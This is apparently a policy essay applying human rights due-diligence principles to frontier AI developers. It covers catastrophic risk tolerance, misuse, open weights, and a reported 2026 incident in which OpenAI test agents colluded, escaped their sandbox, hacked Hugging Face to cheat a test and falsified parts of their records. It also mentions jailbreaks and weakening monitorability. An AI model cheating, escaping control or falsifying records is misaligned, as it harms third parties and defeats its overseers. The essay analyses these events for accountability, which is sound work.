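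The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group that works across Southeast Asia, objects to the language of risk itself. In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco argues that this language puts human rights next to "manageable business uncertainties" and turns violations into probabilities that a company can manage, or even accept for the sake of a better future. Linis-Dinco points to harms already happening to Congolese cobalt miners and to data labellers who earn one to three dollars an hour sorting violent images, and wants binding laws to deal with these harms.

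The OECD's wording gives this objection some support. Its introduction refers to "actual and potential adverse impacts (i.e., risks)", which groups people AI has already harmed with people it may harm. NomoGaia also counts some harms as risks even when they are certain. Someone already denied a loan because of a biased model needs a remedy, and it would be odd to call that person's situation a risk.

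It is best to distinguish actual harm, which a company must remedy, from potential harm, which it must prevent, as the United Nations guide does. The OECD's glossary also calls its concept of risk "outward-facing", meaning that it concerns harm to people, society and the environment rather than business uncertainties. Without discussing probabilities, a campaigner could say little about extinction before it happened. McCarthy holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk. On his view, a developer that risks everyone's life may already be violating their rights, but he still needs to know how large the risk is to judge whether anything could justify it.

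Linis-Dinco's worry is still strong where a company uses its ranking of harms to delay helping people it has already harmed. Principle 24 covers actual harms as well as potential ones, so a developer might tell the rejected loan applicants to wait while it studies the risk of extinction. The United Nations guide allows this only if the company cannot reasonably do both. A frontier developer with enough staff to look for signs of loss of control can also reopen the loan applications.

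### Finding a harm that nobody has suffered

A company can't rank a danger that nobody has noticed. Companies usually look for harms by talking to the people they may affect. The OECD recommends consulting workers, unions and communities before and during a project, with special efforts to reach the most vulnerable. This is effective when a project pollutes a village well, because the villagers may notice the taste before the company tests the water.

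Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so nobody can describe one from experience. Testing OpenAI's agents might have revealed that they could break into Hugging Face's servers, but interviewing Hugging Face's users probably would not have. The OECD also acknowledges that a company with hundreds of AI systems may not be able to consult people about each one, that development may outpace consultation, and that many people know too little about AI to judge its dangers. When a risk affects everyone on Earth, a company also has to decide whom to consult.

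Interviews still help a developer understand how bad a harm would be. A hospital engineer can explain how long the generators would last after an attack on the power grid, and dialysis patients can explain what would happen to them once the generators stopped. People can also say whether they are willing to bear a risk in exchange for the developer's products, which no test of a model can reveal. But the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

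Raman and colleagues propose a way to combine testing with the UN's idea of severity. An evaluator first chooses a task that could affect people's rights, then designs measures of scale, scope and likelihood, and interprets the results for each right at stake. They tried this by giving five language models instructions in various styles to write headlines for articles about Donald Trump's false claim in 2024 that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets.

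For the right of access to information, the study measured scale by whether a headline corrected the falsehood. About 53% of headlines corrected it explicitly, 28% by implication and 18.5% not at all. The share of headlines in each group was the measure of likelihood. For scope, the study measured how often an uncorrected headline mentioned Haitians or migrants. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected least often, in 13.8% of its headlines, but 72.8% of those headlines referred to ethnicity, which a single accuracy score would not have shown.

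A catastrophic risk would be hard to measure in the same way. Evaluators can estimate how often a model writes a misleading headline by asking it for a few hundred. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million attempts, they would need about 3 million attempts without a failure, and about 3 billion for once in a billion. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and nobody can safely stage a real catastrophe. Raman and colleagues point out that even a rare failure can be a substantial risk in a task that people perform very often. For example, a failure that occurs once in a billion answers would happen about once a day in a system that gives a billion answers a day.

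The researchers also leave remediability out of their measurements and consider it only when interpreting the results, because it depends on who uses the model. A newspaper, for example, may have an editor who will catch a bad headline. That reasoning makes sense for journalism, but extinction cannot be repaired no matter who uses the model, so a score based only on a model's outputs would omit one of the main reasons for treating extinction differently.

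### Developers have not defined tolerable risk either

The companies that build frontier models have their own safety frameworks, which deal with catastrophic risk directly and might provide the limit that the Guiding Principles lack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers scored written commitments, not what companies do in practice, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write one of the frameworks.

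Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and nearly all scored below 10%. Several described outcomes they wanted to avoid, but none set a maximum probability for an outcome of a given severity. OpenAI, for instance, counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but had no equivalent for loss of control. An attack that killed 1,000 people could meet xAI's threshold but might fall short of OpenAI's. Neither definition helps decide whether a 1% yearly chance of such an attack is too high.

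The frameworks also do badly at finding unfamiliar dangers. Most companies watch for two to four kinds of risk that they chose in advance, and none commits to a process for discovering new ones, so their testers may miss a danger that is not on the list. Human rights assessments have a similar weakness, because an interviewer may miss a danger that nobody has experienced.

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for a company to state its risk tolerance openly. Otherwise, the company sets its tolerance implicitly through the precautions it chooses, which outsiders can't easily examine. Publishing a figure would also let outsiders see if the company later weakened its standard. But almost none of the companies said they had sought outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept. Publishing a number would be an improvement, but it would not entitle a company to choose that number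 for everyone else.

The Guiding Principles leave room for lawmakers to set the acceptable probability of a catastrophe. The rule about starting with the most severe harms applies only "in the absence of specific legal guidance", according to the official commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*. A legislature could therefore set a maximum probability for mass death, much as safety regulators do for some industrial hazards, and require developers to show that their risk is below it. Companies would still order their work by severity, but they would no longer decide alone how much danger the public must accept.

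## Who answers when others misuse a released capability?

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital turns ambulances away, and a patient dies on the way to another hospital. The criminal caused the death, but the developer should help provide remedy if it contributed to the harm. It does not have to if the harm is only directly linked to its product. Nobody may ever find the criminal, so the family could get nothing unless national law imposes strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was.

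A developer would rarely count as causing such an attack. According to BSR, a company causes a harm when its own acts or omissions are enough to bring it about, and here a person chose the target and gave the orders. (This reasoning would not apply if an AI system attacked a hospital against its developer's intentions.) The dispute is therefore mostly about contribution and direct linkage.

### When a developer contributes

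In one of BSR's examples of direct linkage, which is close to the hospital case, a developer offers a general-purpose chatbot with robust protections, and bad actors jailbreak it to run disinformation campaigns. To decide when a company has contributed to a harm rather than only being linked to it, BSR relies on guidance from B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies. Under that guidance, a company may contribute by facilitating or encouraging the harm, or by failing to act on a danger it knew or should have known about.

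B-Tech defines facilitation as adding to the conditions that make it possible for someone else to do harm. Taken literally, this covers every capable model and every laptop. B-Tech's examples are narrower: a company customises a product in a way that makes misuse more likely, or supplies a component that turns out to be a critical factor in the harm. On that reading, it matters how much the model added. The developer's part was small if the hospital's attacker was a skilled intruder who used the model to save a few hours, but the model was critical if the attacker could not have broken in without it. Similarly, a model that supplies the expertise someone lacks to make a pathogen adds far more than one that repeats a biology textbook.

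A developer can foresee that someone will try to use its model to attack a hospital, even if it can't know which one. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million of them wants to do serious harm, that is 100 people. A report to the UN Human Rights Council on technology companies says that they must anticipate harm from the use of their products. Criminal complicity has a stricter test. According to the commentary on Principle 17 of the Guiding Principles, the usual international standard for aiding a crime is knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime. A developer that knows only that some user may attack something would seldom meet that standard, though it could still have contributed to the harm under the Principles.

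A developer that never tested its model for hacking skills could say it did not know about them. The words "should have known" rule out that excuse, much as the European Court of Human Rights refused to let Italy benefit from failing to investigate its buried waste.

The standard for safeguards is less clear. B-Tech describes a company that "fails to take any action", which could excuse a developer that had installed only a minimal filter. BSR's flowchart is stricter and treats a company as contributing to the harm unless its efforts to prevent it are of sufficient quality. One well-known gap is that models are much easier to jailbreak in languages with little training data, as participants heard at the Geneva meeting that the Global Network Initiative reported on. A developer that tests its refusals only in English can therefore foresee where they will fail.

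When a company encourages others to cause harm, it usually does so through marketing. The United Nations guide to the Guiding Principles mentions companies accused of contributing to child obesity by aiming sugary food and drinks at children, even though nobody forces a family to buy them. Advertising a model as never refusing a request comes much closer to inviting attacks on hospitals than advertising it as good at programming, which does not invite them.

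Some safeguards might be better left to companies that build products on top of a model. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) warns that comprehensive safeguards in the underlying model may be neither possible nor appropriate, because its developer does not yet know how others will use it. This argument is convincing for bias, which depends on whether the model is scoring loan applications or writing poems. It is much less convincing for pathogens. Almost nobody outside a specialist laboratory has a good reason to ask for help with them, so a developer can refuse without knowing the context. Hacking is a harder case, because a hospital's security team and someone attacking the hospital may send the model the same request.

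The UN B-Tech Project gives the model's developer a large role. Its *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) described thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced models as an important basis for managing risk along the whole chain. An earlier B-Tech paper, *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), tells companies to look for harm from design, promotion and licensing as well as from use. But B-Tech's current project with BSR concentrates on products that other companies adapt from advanced models. Its practical guide, due in early 2027, may not do much to help a frontier developer decide whether to release a model.

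### A licence is not an excuse

Arms manufacturers have had the same problem for much longer, since their customers are the ones who use the weapons. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022) applies the Guiding Principles to weapons and to dual-use goods, including software and cloud services that armed forces use. Many arms companies argue that they need not assess how a buyer will use a weapon, because their government did so when it approved the export. The Working Group rejects this argument because companies have a responsibility of their own and governments have reasons to approve bad sales, including jobs in a legislator's district, alliances, and officials who go on to work for the industry.

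When the US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, it removed a legal obstacle, but Anthropic still had to judge for itself whether people could use the models to do serious harm.

The arms trade is a less useful guide to the line between contribution and linkage, because the Working Group does not draw that line. Missiles also have no peaceful use to protect, and their manufacturers have a few known buyers whose records they can check. A chatbot company may have millions of customers it knows only by an email address.

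The arms industry's record is also a warning about voluntary standards. The Working Group found that arms companies still largely fail to look for harm from the use of their products. *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, a 2026 draft, found no arms company that had met its human rights responsibilities. The draft extends the responsibility to look for such harm to AI companies whose systems help choose military targets.

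### The same model, released three ways

A developer's leverage over misuse depends heavily on how it releases a model. It can limit access to customers it has vetted, offer a public service with safeguards, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

| | Restricted access | General service with safeguards | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Organisations that the developer has vetted | Anyone with an account | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
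| What the developer can see | Who its customers are and usually what they do | What happens on its servers, but often not who is behind it | Almost nothing |
| What the developer can do after an attack | End the contract | Close the account, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model | Warn people and publish a safer version, while old copies go on working |

If access is restricted, the hospital's attacker would need to work for a vetted customer or steal its login. The developer may offer these customers a model with fewer safeguards, which makes careful vetting more important. If the service is open to the public, the attacker can sign up, but the developer can monitor use for signs of an attack. An attacker who loses one account can open another, although any improved safeguards will apply to that account too.

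Once a model's weights are public, its developer can restrict its use only through a licence, which will not deter someone willing to attack a hospital. The NTIA, a US telecommunications policy agency, noted in 2024 that nobody monitors such models and that retraining them takes less and less computing power, which helps people who want to misuse them.

This is a problem for the Guiding Principles, because a company that cannot gain enough leverage is supposed to consider ending the relationship, and a developer that has published its weights cannot cut off the people using them. Direct linkage also depends on a business relationship, and it is hard to argue that a developer has one with a stranger who copied the weights from somebody else's website. However, BSR does count individual users as part of the value chain. A rule that let a company escape responsibility by making sure it never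 knew its users would also reward the wrong behaviour.

It makes more sense to treat publishing a model's weights as the developer's last chance to use its leverage. The developer then has to finish its due diligence before publishing, because it will have few ways to correct a mistake afterward. If its tests show that the model could seriously help an unskilled person carry out an attack, publishing the weights looks like contribution, even where offering the same model through a well-guarded service would only be linkage. If the model adds little to what attackers can already do, publishing it does not change much.

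### Fable, Mythos and Kimi

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Access to Mythos is restricted, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it.

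The arrangement should help a hospital's defenders more than its attackers. But a jailbreak of Fable might expose abilities that Anthropic meant to keep for Mythos customers. In June, US officials had a similar fear about the previous versions, and Anthropic suspended access, as Domino and Weedon describe. Anthropic could suspend access only because it had kept the weights.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, could not rely on that option for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it published the model's weights on 4 November, 12 days after launch. It tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training.

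Leaving material out of training can seem to have a large or small effect on the same test, depending on the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that the previous model scored 20% on a hacking test, and that the new model would have scored 80% but scores 60% without the material. The new model fails twice as often as it would have done, 40% of the time instead of 20%, but it keeps two-thirds of its gain over the previous model (40 of 60 percentage points). Unlike a filter, leaving material out has an effect that stays with every copy of the weights, though other people can reverse it by training their copies further.

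Moonshot clearly took some action against a danger it could foresee. It would be hard to judge from a test score whether it did enough, because the score measures how many tasks a model completes, not how many hospitals it puts at risk. Removing the material may also have made the model less useful to people who want to test their own networks.

### If a rival would have released it anyway

A developer may answer that attackers would have had the capability without its model. This is a fair point if similar help is already available, because a model that adds nothing is hardly a critical factor in a crime. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) calls marginal risk the critical question, meaning how much danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older technology, and found little evidence about it at the time. But the answer has to come from tests of the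 model in question, because very little about the models of 2026 can be inferred from evidence about those of 2023.

The argument is weaker when the rival's model does not exist yet. The developer is then relying on a prediction that serves its own interests, and waiting has some value even if the prediction is right. The earlier example assumed a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. If a rival would release an equivalent model in six months, holding back until then avoids about five expected deaths and gives hospitals that time to repair their systems.

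Three developers could also each justify releasing the capability by pointing to the other two. All three would then release it, and on this reasoning none would be responsible. Governments make a similar argument about weapons. The Working Group reports that they approve arms exports partly to keep competing states from arming their allies instead, and lists this among the reasons weapons keep reaching armies that abuse human rights.

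A company can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway, just as a getaway driver helps with a robbery even if another driver would have taken the job. But rival developers may limit how much good one developer can do by holding back alone. This is a reason to seek common rules, and Principle 19 already recommends working with others to gain leverage.

### The rights of people who want the model

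Restricting a model can harm people too. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress and the freedom that research needs. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the US government that broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks could undermine democratic values. Stanford HAI credits open models with reducing market concentration, speeding up innovation and making AI more transparent. It also warns that licensing rules and liability for other people's misuse would fall hardest on developers of open models.

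Defenders have the most urgent claim. A hospital needs to find the flaws in its network before a criminal does, and a model that is good at attacking networks is also good at finding their flaws. This argument is stronger for software than for biology. A hospital can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop and distribute, and people would die during those months.

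Vetting also favours organisations that a developer has heard of. A large American security firm can apply for access to Mythos more easily than the only computer technician at a district hospital in Malawi. Participants in Geneva wanted a safety system that does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West, but restricted access could easily concentrate them there.

These rights are a stronger argument against a government ban than against a single company's decision to withhold a model. A state that forbids researchers to publish their work interferes with their freedom directly. A company that keeps its own model private usually does not, because the United Nations defines an adverse impact as one that takes something away from people, and they never had access to the model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already depend on could meet that definition. BSR goes further than the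 definition and recommends that developers consider how limiting access to any model might harm people's rights.

### Weighing access against a small chance of mass harm

BSR bases its method for handling conflicting rights, called counterbalancing, on the reasoning of human rights courts. A company using it asks whether people can still enjoy the core of the restricted right in another way, and whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, is necessary, is the least intrusive option and avoids discrimination.

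BSR gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to discuss elections because it might give false answers. Preventing false answers is a legitimate aim, and voters can find the information elsewhere. But a total ban may be excessive if the chatbot can reliably give polling dates, and a developer might justify stricter limits in the month of the election than at other times. The developer can revise these limits as circumstances change, which it cannot do once it has published the model's weights.

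The method works reasonably well for choosing between restrictions. Preventing mass murder is a legitimate aim. If a developer can achieve it by blocking help with pathogens, it has no reason to withhold the whole model from biology students. But the method has no rule for how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a restriction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model's weights creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, but also helps hospitals and researchers save 1,500 lives a year. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, so the expected net gain is 500. Each person's risk of dying in the attack is 1 in 8 million a year, which is below the limits that Hansson reports.

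The Guiding Principles do not allow a company to offset harm with benefits, so if the 1,500 lives are a benefit of the product, they cannot excuse the risk. Yet BSR accepts trade-offs between conflicting rights, and the patients also have a right to life and health. The result depends on whether withholding the weights would infringe the patients' rights or merely fail to help them. Under the UN's definition of an adverse impact, withholding them would usually count as a failure to help, which favours caution about new models. That is a weak basis for a decision that could lead to 500 deaths a year, and the patients' families could reasonably find it unconvincing.

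Comparing ways of releasing the model can sometimes avoid the problem. If restricted access cut the chance of the attack to a tenth and still saved 1,200 lives a year, the net gain would be 1,100 lives. People who add up lives and people who refuse to offset them would both prefer it to publication. But if vetting kept out so many hospitals that restricted access saved only 300 lives, the net gain would fall to 200, and the two groups would disagree again. A developer that wants to keep its weights private therefore has a strong reason to get the model to defenders who would struggle to apply for it. It can also publish the weights later if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared, but it cannot take them back once they are published.

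## Who answers when an AI system escapes its developer's control?

In the hospital example, a criminal chose the target and used the model as a tool. If an AI system attacks a hospital against its developer's intentions, there is no criminal to share the responsibility. This might make it easier to hold the company responsible, because its own activity caused the damage, or harder, because nobody intended the attack and perhaps nobody foresaw it. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case for testing both arguments.

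### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in a closed environment where agents were supposed to work separately. Many of the agents began exchanging messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat on the test. Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

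The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI writes in a longer technical report that they also downloaded four private code repositories, took a private file from one user's account and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had found no tampering with public models but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' or partners' data.

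The UN's human rights covenants protect people, so Hugging Face is not a rights-holder. The rights-holders are the people whose private data or login details the agents used, and the right at stake is mainly privacy. The harm reported so far was fairly mild, but the potential harm was much greater, since agents with the same skills could have ended up in a hospital's network. Due diligence covers potential harm too, so a company cannot dismiss a near miss because the damage was small.

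The incident fits the looser definitions of loss of control, but not the stricter one in the *International AI Safety Report*. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for days, and the company did not know they were attacking anyone else. But once its staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, they shut the tests down.

### Causing harm without meaning to

OpenAI built the models, chose the test, decided how many agents to run and ran them on its own systems. No customer shared responsibility for the breach. OpenAI's own acts were enough to bring it about, so under BSR's criterion the company caused the harm and has the strictest set of responsibilities.

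This holds even when the company intended no harm, because an adverse impact depends on what happens to a person's rights. If a mining company's dam bursts, the company has caused the flood even though nobody there wanted the dam to fail.

Under criminal law, a prosecutor might find no one to charge when AI agents hack another company. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. The agents cannot stand trial, and the staff who started them did not order a break-in. Human rights norms have an advantage here because they apply to the company even if no individual is guilty.

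A developer should not be able to claim that its agent was a separate actor and that the developer only contributed to what the agent did. An agent has no money, no contract and no legal standing, so it cannot compensate anyone. Companies generally have to answer even for employees, who have wills of their own. If developers could treat their systems as third parties, they would become less responsible as they made those systems more autonomous.

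A better objection is that the harm was unforeseeable, since nobody can prevent a harm they could not have anticipated. Close observers disagreed about whether the Hugging Face attack was predictable. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called it "exactly what has been predicted". One of the three investigators wrote a personal account with the opposite message, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence).

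Both reactions are reasonable, because people can foresee a type of accident without foreseeing its scale. A chemical company should expect leaks, even if it cannot say which valve will fail. Researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems sometimes cheat to get a better score. OpenAI gave agents with strong hacking skills a set of tasks, some of which no model had ever solved. The company could have foreseen that some agents would hack something they were not supposed to, although hardly anyone would have guessed that 700 would do it together.

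Principle 22, on remedy, also makes no exception for harm the company did not foresee. Foresight matters mainly for judging whether the company should have prevented the harm. The absence of a human wrongdoer therefore makes it easier to attribute the harm, but harder to judge how much the company was at fault.

Attribution is more complicated when a customer runs the system. Suppose a travel agency uses an agent to book rooms, and the agent breaks into a hotel's computers to get a lower price. The agency causes the harm, because the agent was doing the agency's work. The developer contributes to the harm if it knew or should have known that the agent tended to behave this way and neither fixed the problem nor warned the agency. If the agency had switched off the developer's safeguards, the developer would have a much better defence.

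Other organisations also played a part in what happened in July. The test's designers had unintentionally included tasks that nobody could solve by the permitted method, which they estimated at 30–40% of the total. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Some of the software OpenAI relied on also had flaws that its makers did not know about. But OpenAI had chosen both the test and the software, and only OpenAI was in a position to see how they worked together.

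### What OpenAI could have noticed, and when

Wijk and colleagues name several human decisions that shaped the incident. OpenAI deliberately turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with large enough budgets to run for days. On 7 July, it approved a restart after a security problem interrupted the tests.

By agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how training had produced the behaviour, or how OpenAI responded. These questions cover most of what one would need to know to judge OpenAI's due diligence, so the evidence about missed warnings comes mainly from the company itself.

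| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | What due diligence called for |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Tell the people responsible for security, and find out whether outsiders were at risk |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the run need not stop | Pause until someone with authority had judged the danger to others |
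| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal system | Treat the agents' behaviour as a danger in its own right, as well as repairing the system |
| 7 July | The tests resumed after repairs | Restart only with close monitoring and a named person in charge |
| 19–21 July | Staff noticed new activity, linked it to Hugging Face and disclosed it | Contain the agents and tell everyone affected |

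The best chance to identify the danger was in May. OpenAI later found that agents had by then used other people's login details to create a repository on Hugging Face. It has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but a thorough review of what agents were doing online in May would probably have turned up Hugging Face by name, six weeks before the breach.

What the internal team saw in May did not reach the leaders responsible for security. When the July outage occurred, they did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Under Principle 19, companies should address this problem by integrating their findings across the business and giving responsibility to people at the appropriate level. At OpenAI, no one who had the information was responsible for deciding whether people outside the company were in danger.

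By 5 July the agents had taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI responded mainly by repairing it. Some allowance for hindsight is fair for earlier signs, such as one agent leaving a note for another, because a laboratory could not finish its tests if it stopped for every oddity. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote only that early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, but in a blog post the same day it wrote "should have". The second wording matters for the Guiding Principles because a company is also responsible for what it should have known.

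The case is less straightforward because the tests had a good purpose. A developer has to find out whether its model could help someone attack a hospital, and it may have to turn off the usual filters to learn what the model can do. Due diligence about misuse therefore created a new danger. But OpenAI could have made the tests safer without making them less accurate. It already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not used them on these tests. A monitor that only watches does not lower the model's score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

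OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These changes are close to the standard in Principle 19, though OpenAI made them after the harm had occurred.

### Harm before there is a product

Human rights guidance for technology companies mostly concerns products. A company following it would consider who will buy a system, how they will use it and whom they might hurt. The model behind most of the July attack had no buyers. Only a small number of OpenAI's employees used it, for research, so a developer following product guidance might not have started assessing the model.

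The Guiding Principles themselves do not have this gap. Principle 13 covers a company's own activities as well as its business relationships, and the commentary on Principle 17 advises starting due diligence as early as possible in a new activity. Training and testing a model are both activities, so they are covered even before the model has customers. Similarly, a mining company that floods a village is responsible for the harm even if it has not yet sold any ore.

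Companies are harder to hold to this responsibility because the public does not know what models they are running. In July, people learned of the breach because it had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which published its disclosure three days before OpenAI noticed anything. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster there. If they had attacked only OpenAI, outsiders might never have heard about it.

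Internal use can also be less safe than public use. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI's customers were therefore better protected than people who had never dealt with the company.

The formal reports that Principle 21 calls for are a partial answer, since research is part of a developer's operations. A developer could describe what its strongest internal models can do and how it supervises them without giving away trade secrets. Mandatory incident reports can reveal some failures, but regular reports could warn people before an incident.

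### Knowing what a system will do

According to the commentary on Principle 15, companies need to "know and show" that they respect human rights. A retailer can find out whether a factory's fire exits are locked, but a frontier developer may not be able to find out what its agents will do, or even what they have done. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

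The problem may be getting worse. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that an agent misbehaved during the institute's own testing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than the researchers expected. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

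A defender of the Guiding Principles can reply that a company has to know its risks but need not predict everything its system will do. An airline cannot predict which engine will fail, but it knows that engines fail and plans for it. If a developer finds that it cannot tell what a model might do, that finding is important information about the risk, and the developer should limit what the model can access or not run it.

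This reply works well for the events of July 2026. The agents wrote out their reasoning, often openly, and OpenAI had tools that could have read it in time but failed to look. A future developer may look carefully and still see nothing wrong, because the model no longer shows its reasoning or has learned to control what it shows. Scrutiny would then shift to the developer's earlier decision to train a model that nobody could supervise. The Guiding Principles allow people to criticise that decision, but they provide no test for how much ignorance is acceptable.

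Showing what happened is also difficult. Agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. These falsifications were obvious, small-scale experiments, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not run the research model that did most of the damage.

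Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI decided who would investigate and what they would see. The investigators took no payment, and they believe they disclosed anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. Investigators would not have this concern if companies could not refuse them.

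OpenAI's disclosures were substantial but incomplete by the standard of Principle 21. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports what METR thinks a thorough investigation would need. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This doesn't require a new human rights standard, but companies would have to give outsiders much more access than they usually do.

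### Responsibility in a race

OpenAI's part in the July breach is clear because its agents carried it out. Competition among developers is a different problem because each company that hurries puts pressure on the others to hurry too, so a disaster at one laboratory may result partly from decisions at all of them.

As an invented example, suppose that five developers each have a 1% chance per year of a disastrous escape, and that each would halve its risk if it weren't afraid of falling behind. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9% a year. That would drop to about 2.5% if all five slowed down, but only to about 4.4% if one did. Each developer is responsible for its own 1%, but no single company created the competition that doubled their risks.

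Human rights guidance addresses harms that several companies cause together. For example, several factories may each release a small amount of waste into a river and together make the water undrinkable. Under the OECD's 2018 general due diligence guidance, a company contributes to a harm if its activities combine with those of others to cause it, as long as its part is more than trivial. The UN human rights office's 2026 report on states' duties likewise called for due diligence to address collective and cumulative harm. A developer could not escape responsibility just because other developers were also racing.

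Besides reducing its own contribution, a frontier developer could use its leverage by sharing what it learns from accidents, agreeing on common limits with its rivals and supporting laws that bind all of them. The comparison with the river is imperfect because a developer, unlike a factory measuring its waste, cannot measure how far its latest release led a rival to cut a test short. The leading companies probably put the most pressure on their rivals, so it makes sense to expect the most from them.

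Some AI developers have begun to discuss slowing down. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to deploy. At the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays. Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic for not responding to the pause, given its earlier statements about pausing development. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published his essay on pacing development in September.

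A common pace among developers suits a cumulative danger because it could remove the part of the risk that comes from fear of falling behind. But under the Guiding Principles, a developer cannot make its precautions depend on its rivals' agreement. In the example, a company that slows down alone barely changes the total danger, but it halves the danger it creates itself. Speed is also only a rough guide to safety. In July, OpenAI could have turned on its monitors without waiting for any other company.

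Competition law often forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit what they produce, even for reasons the public might welcome. Developers that want a shared limit may therefore need governments to set or at least permit it.

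## What can remedy mean when the harm cannot be repaired?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could try to put things right by telling the people whose data its agents took, deleting the copies and paying for the clean-up. If a future system killed a million people, its developer could not bring them back and probably could not afford to compensate their families.

### What the Guiding Principles promise victims

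Companies owe remedy under Principle 22, and Principle 25 requires states to ensure, through courts or other means, that victims within their territory or jurisdiction can get an effective remedy. Under the United Nations commentary on Principle 25, remedy can include apologies, compensation, and the prevention of harm through injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) or guarantees that the harm will not happen again.

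People can use the complaints channels in Principle 29 if a company has harmed them or if they believe it will, and they need not allege a human rights abuse. Under Principle 30, industry bodies with human rights standards should provide such channels too. Principle 31 requires that people know about a channel, trust it and have enough information and advice to use it on fair terms. A company must reach an agreement with the people complaining or let an independent third party decide, rather than rule on complaints against itself.

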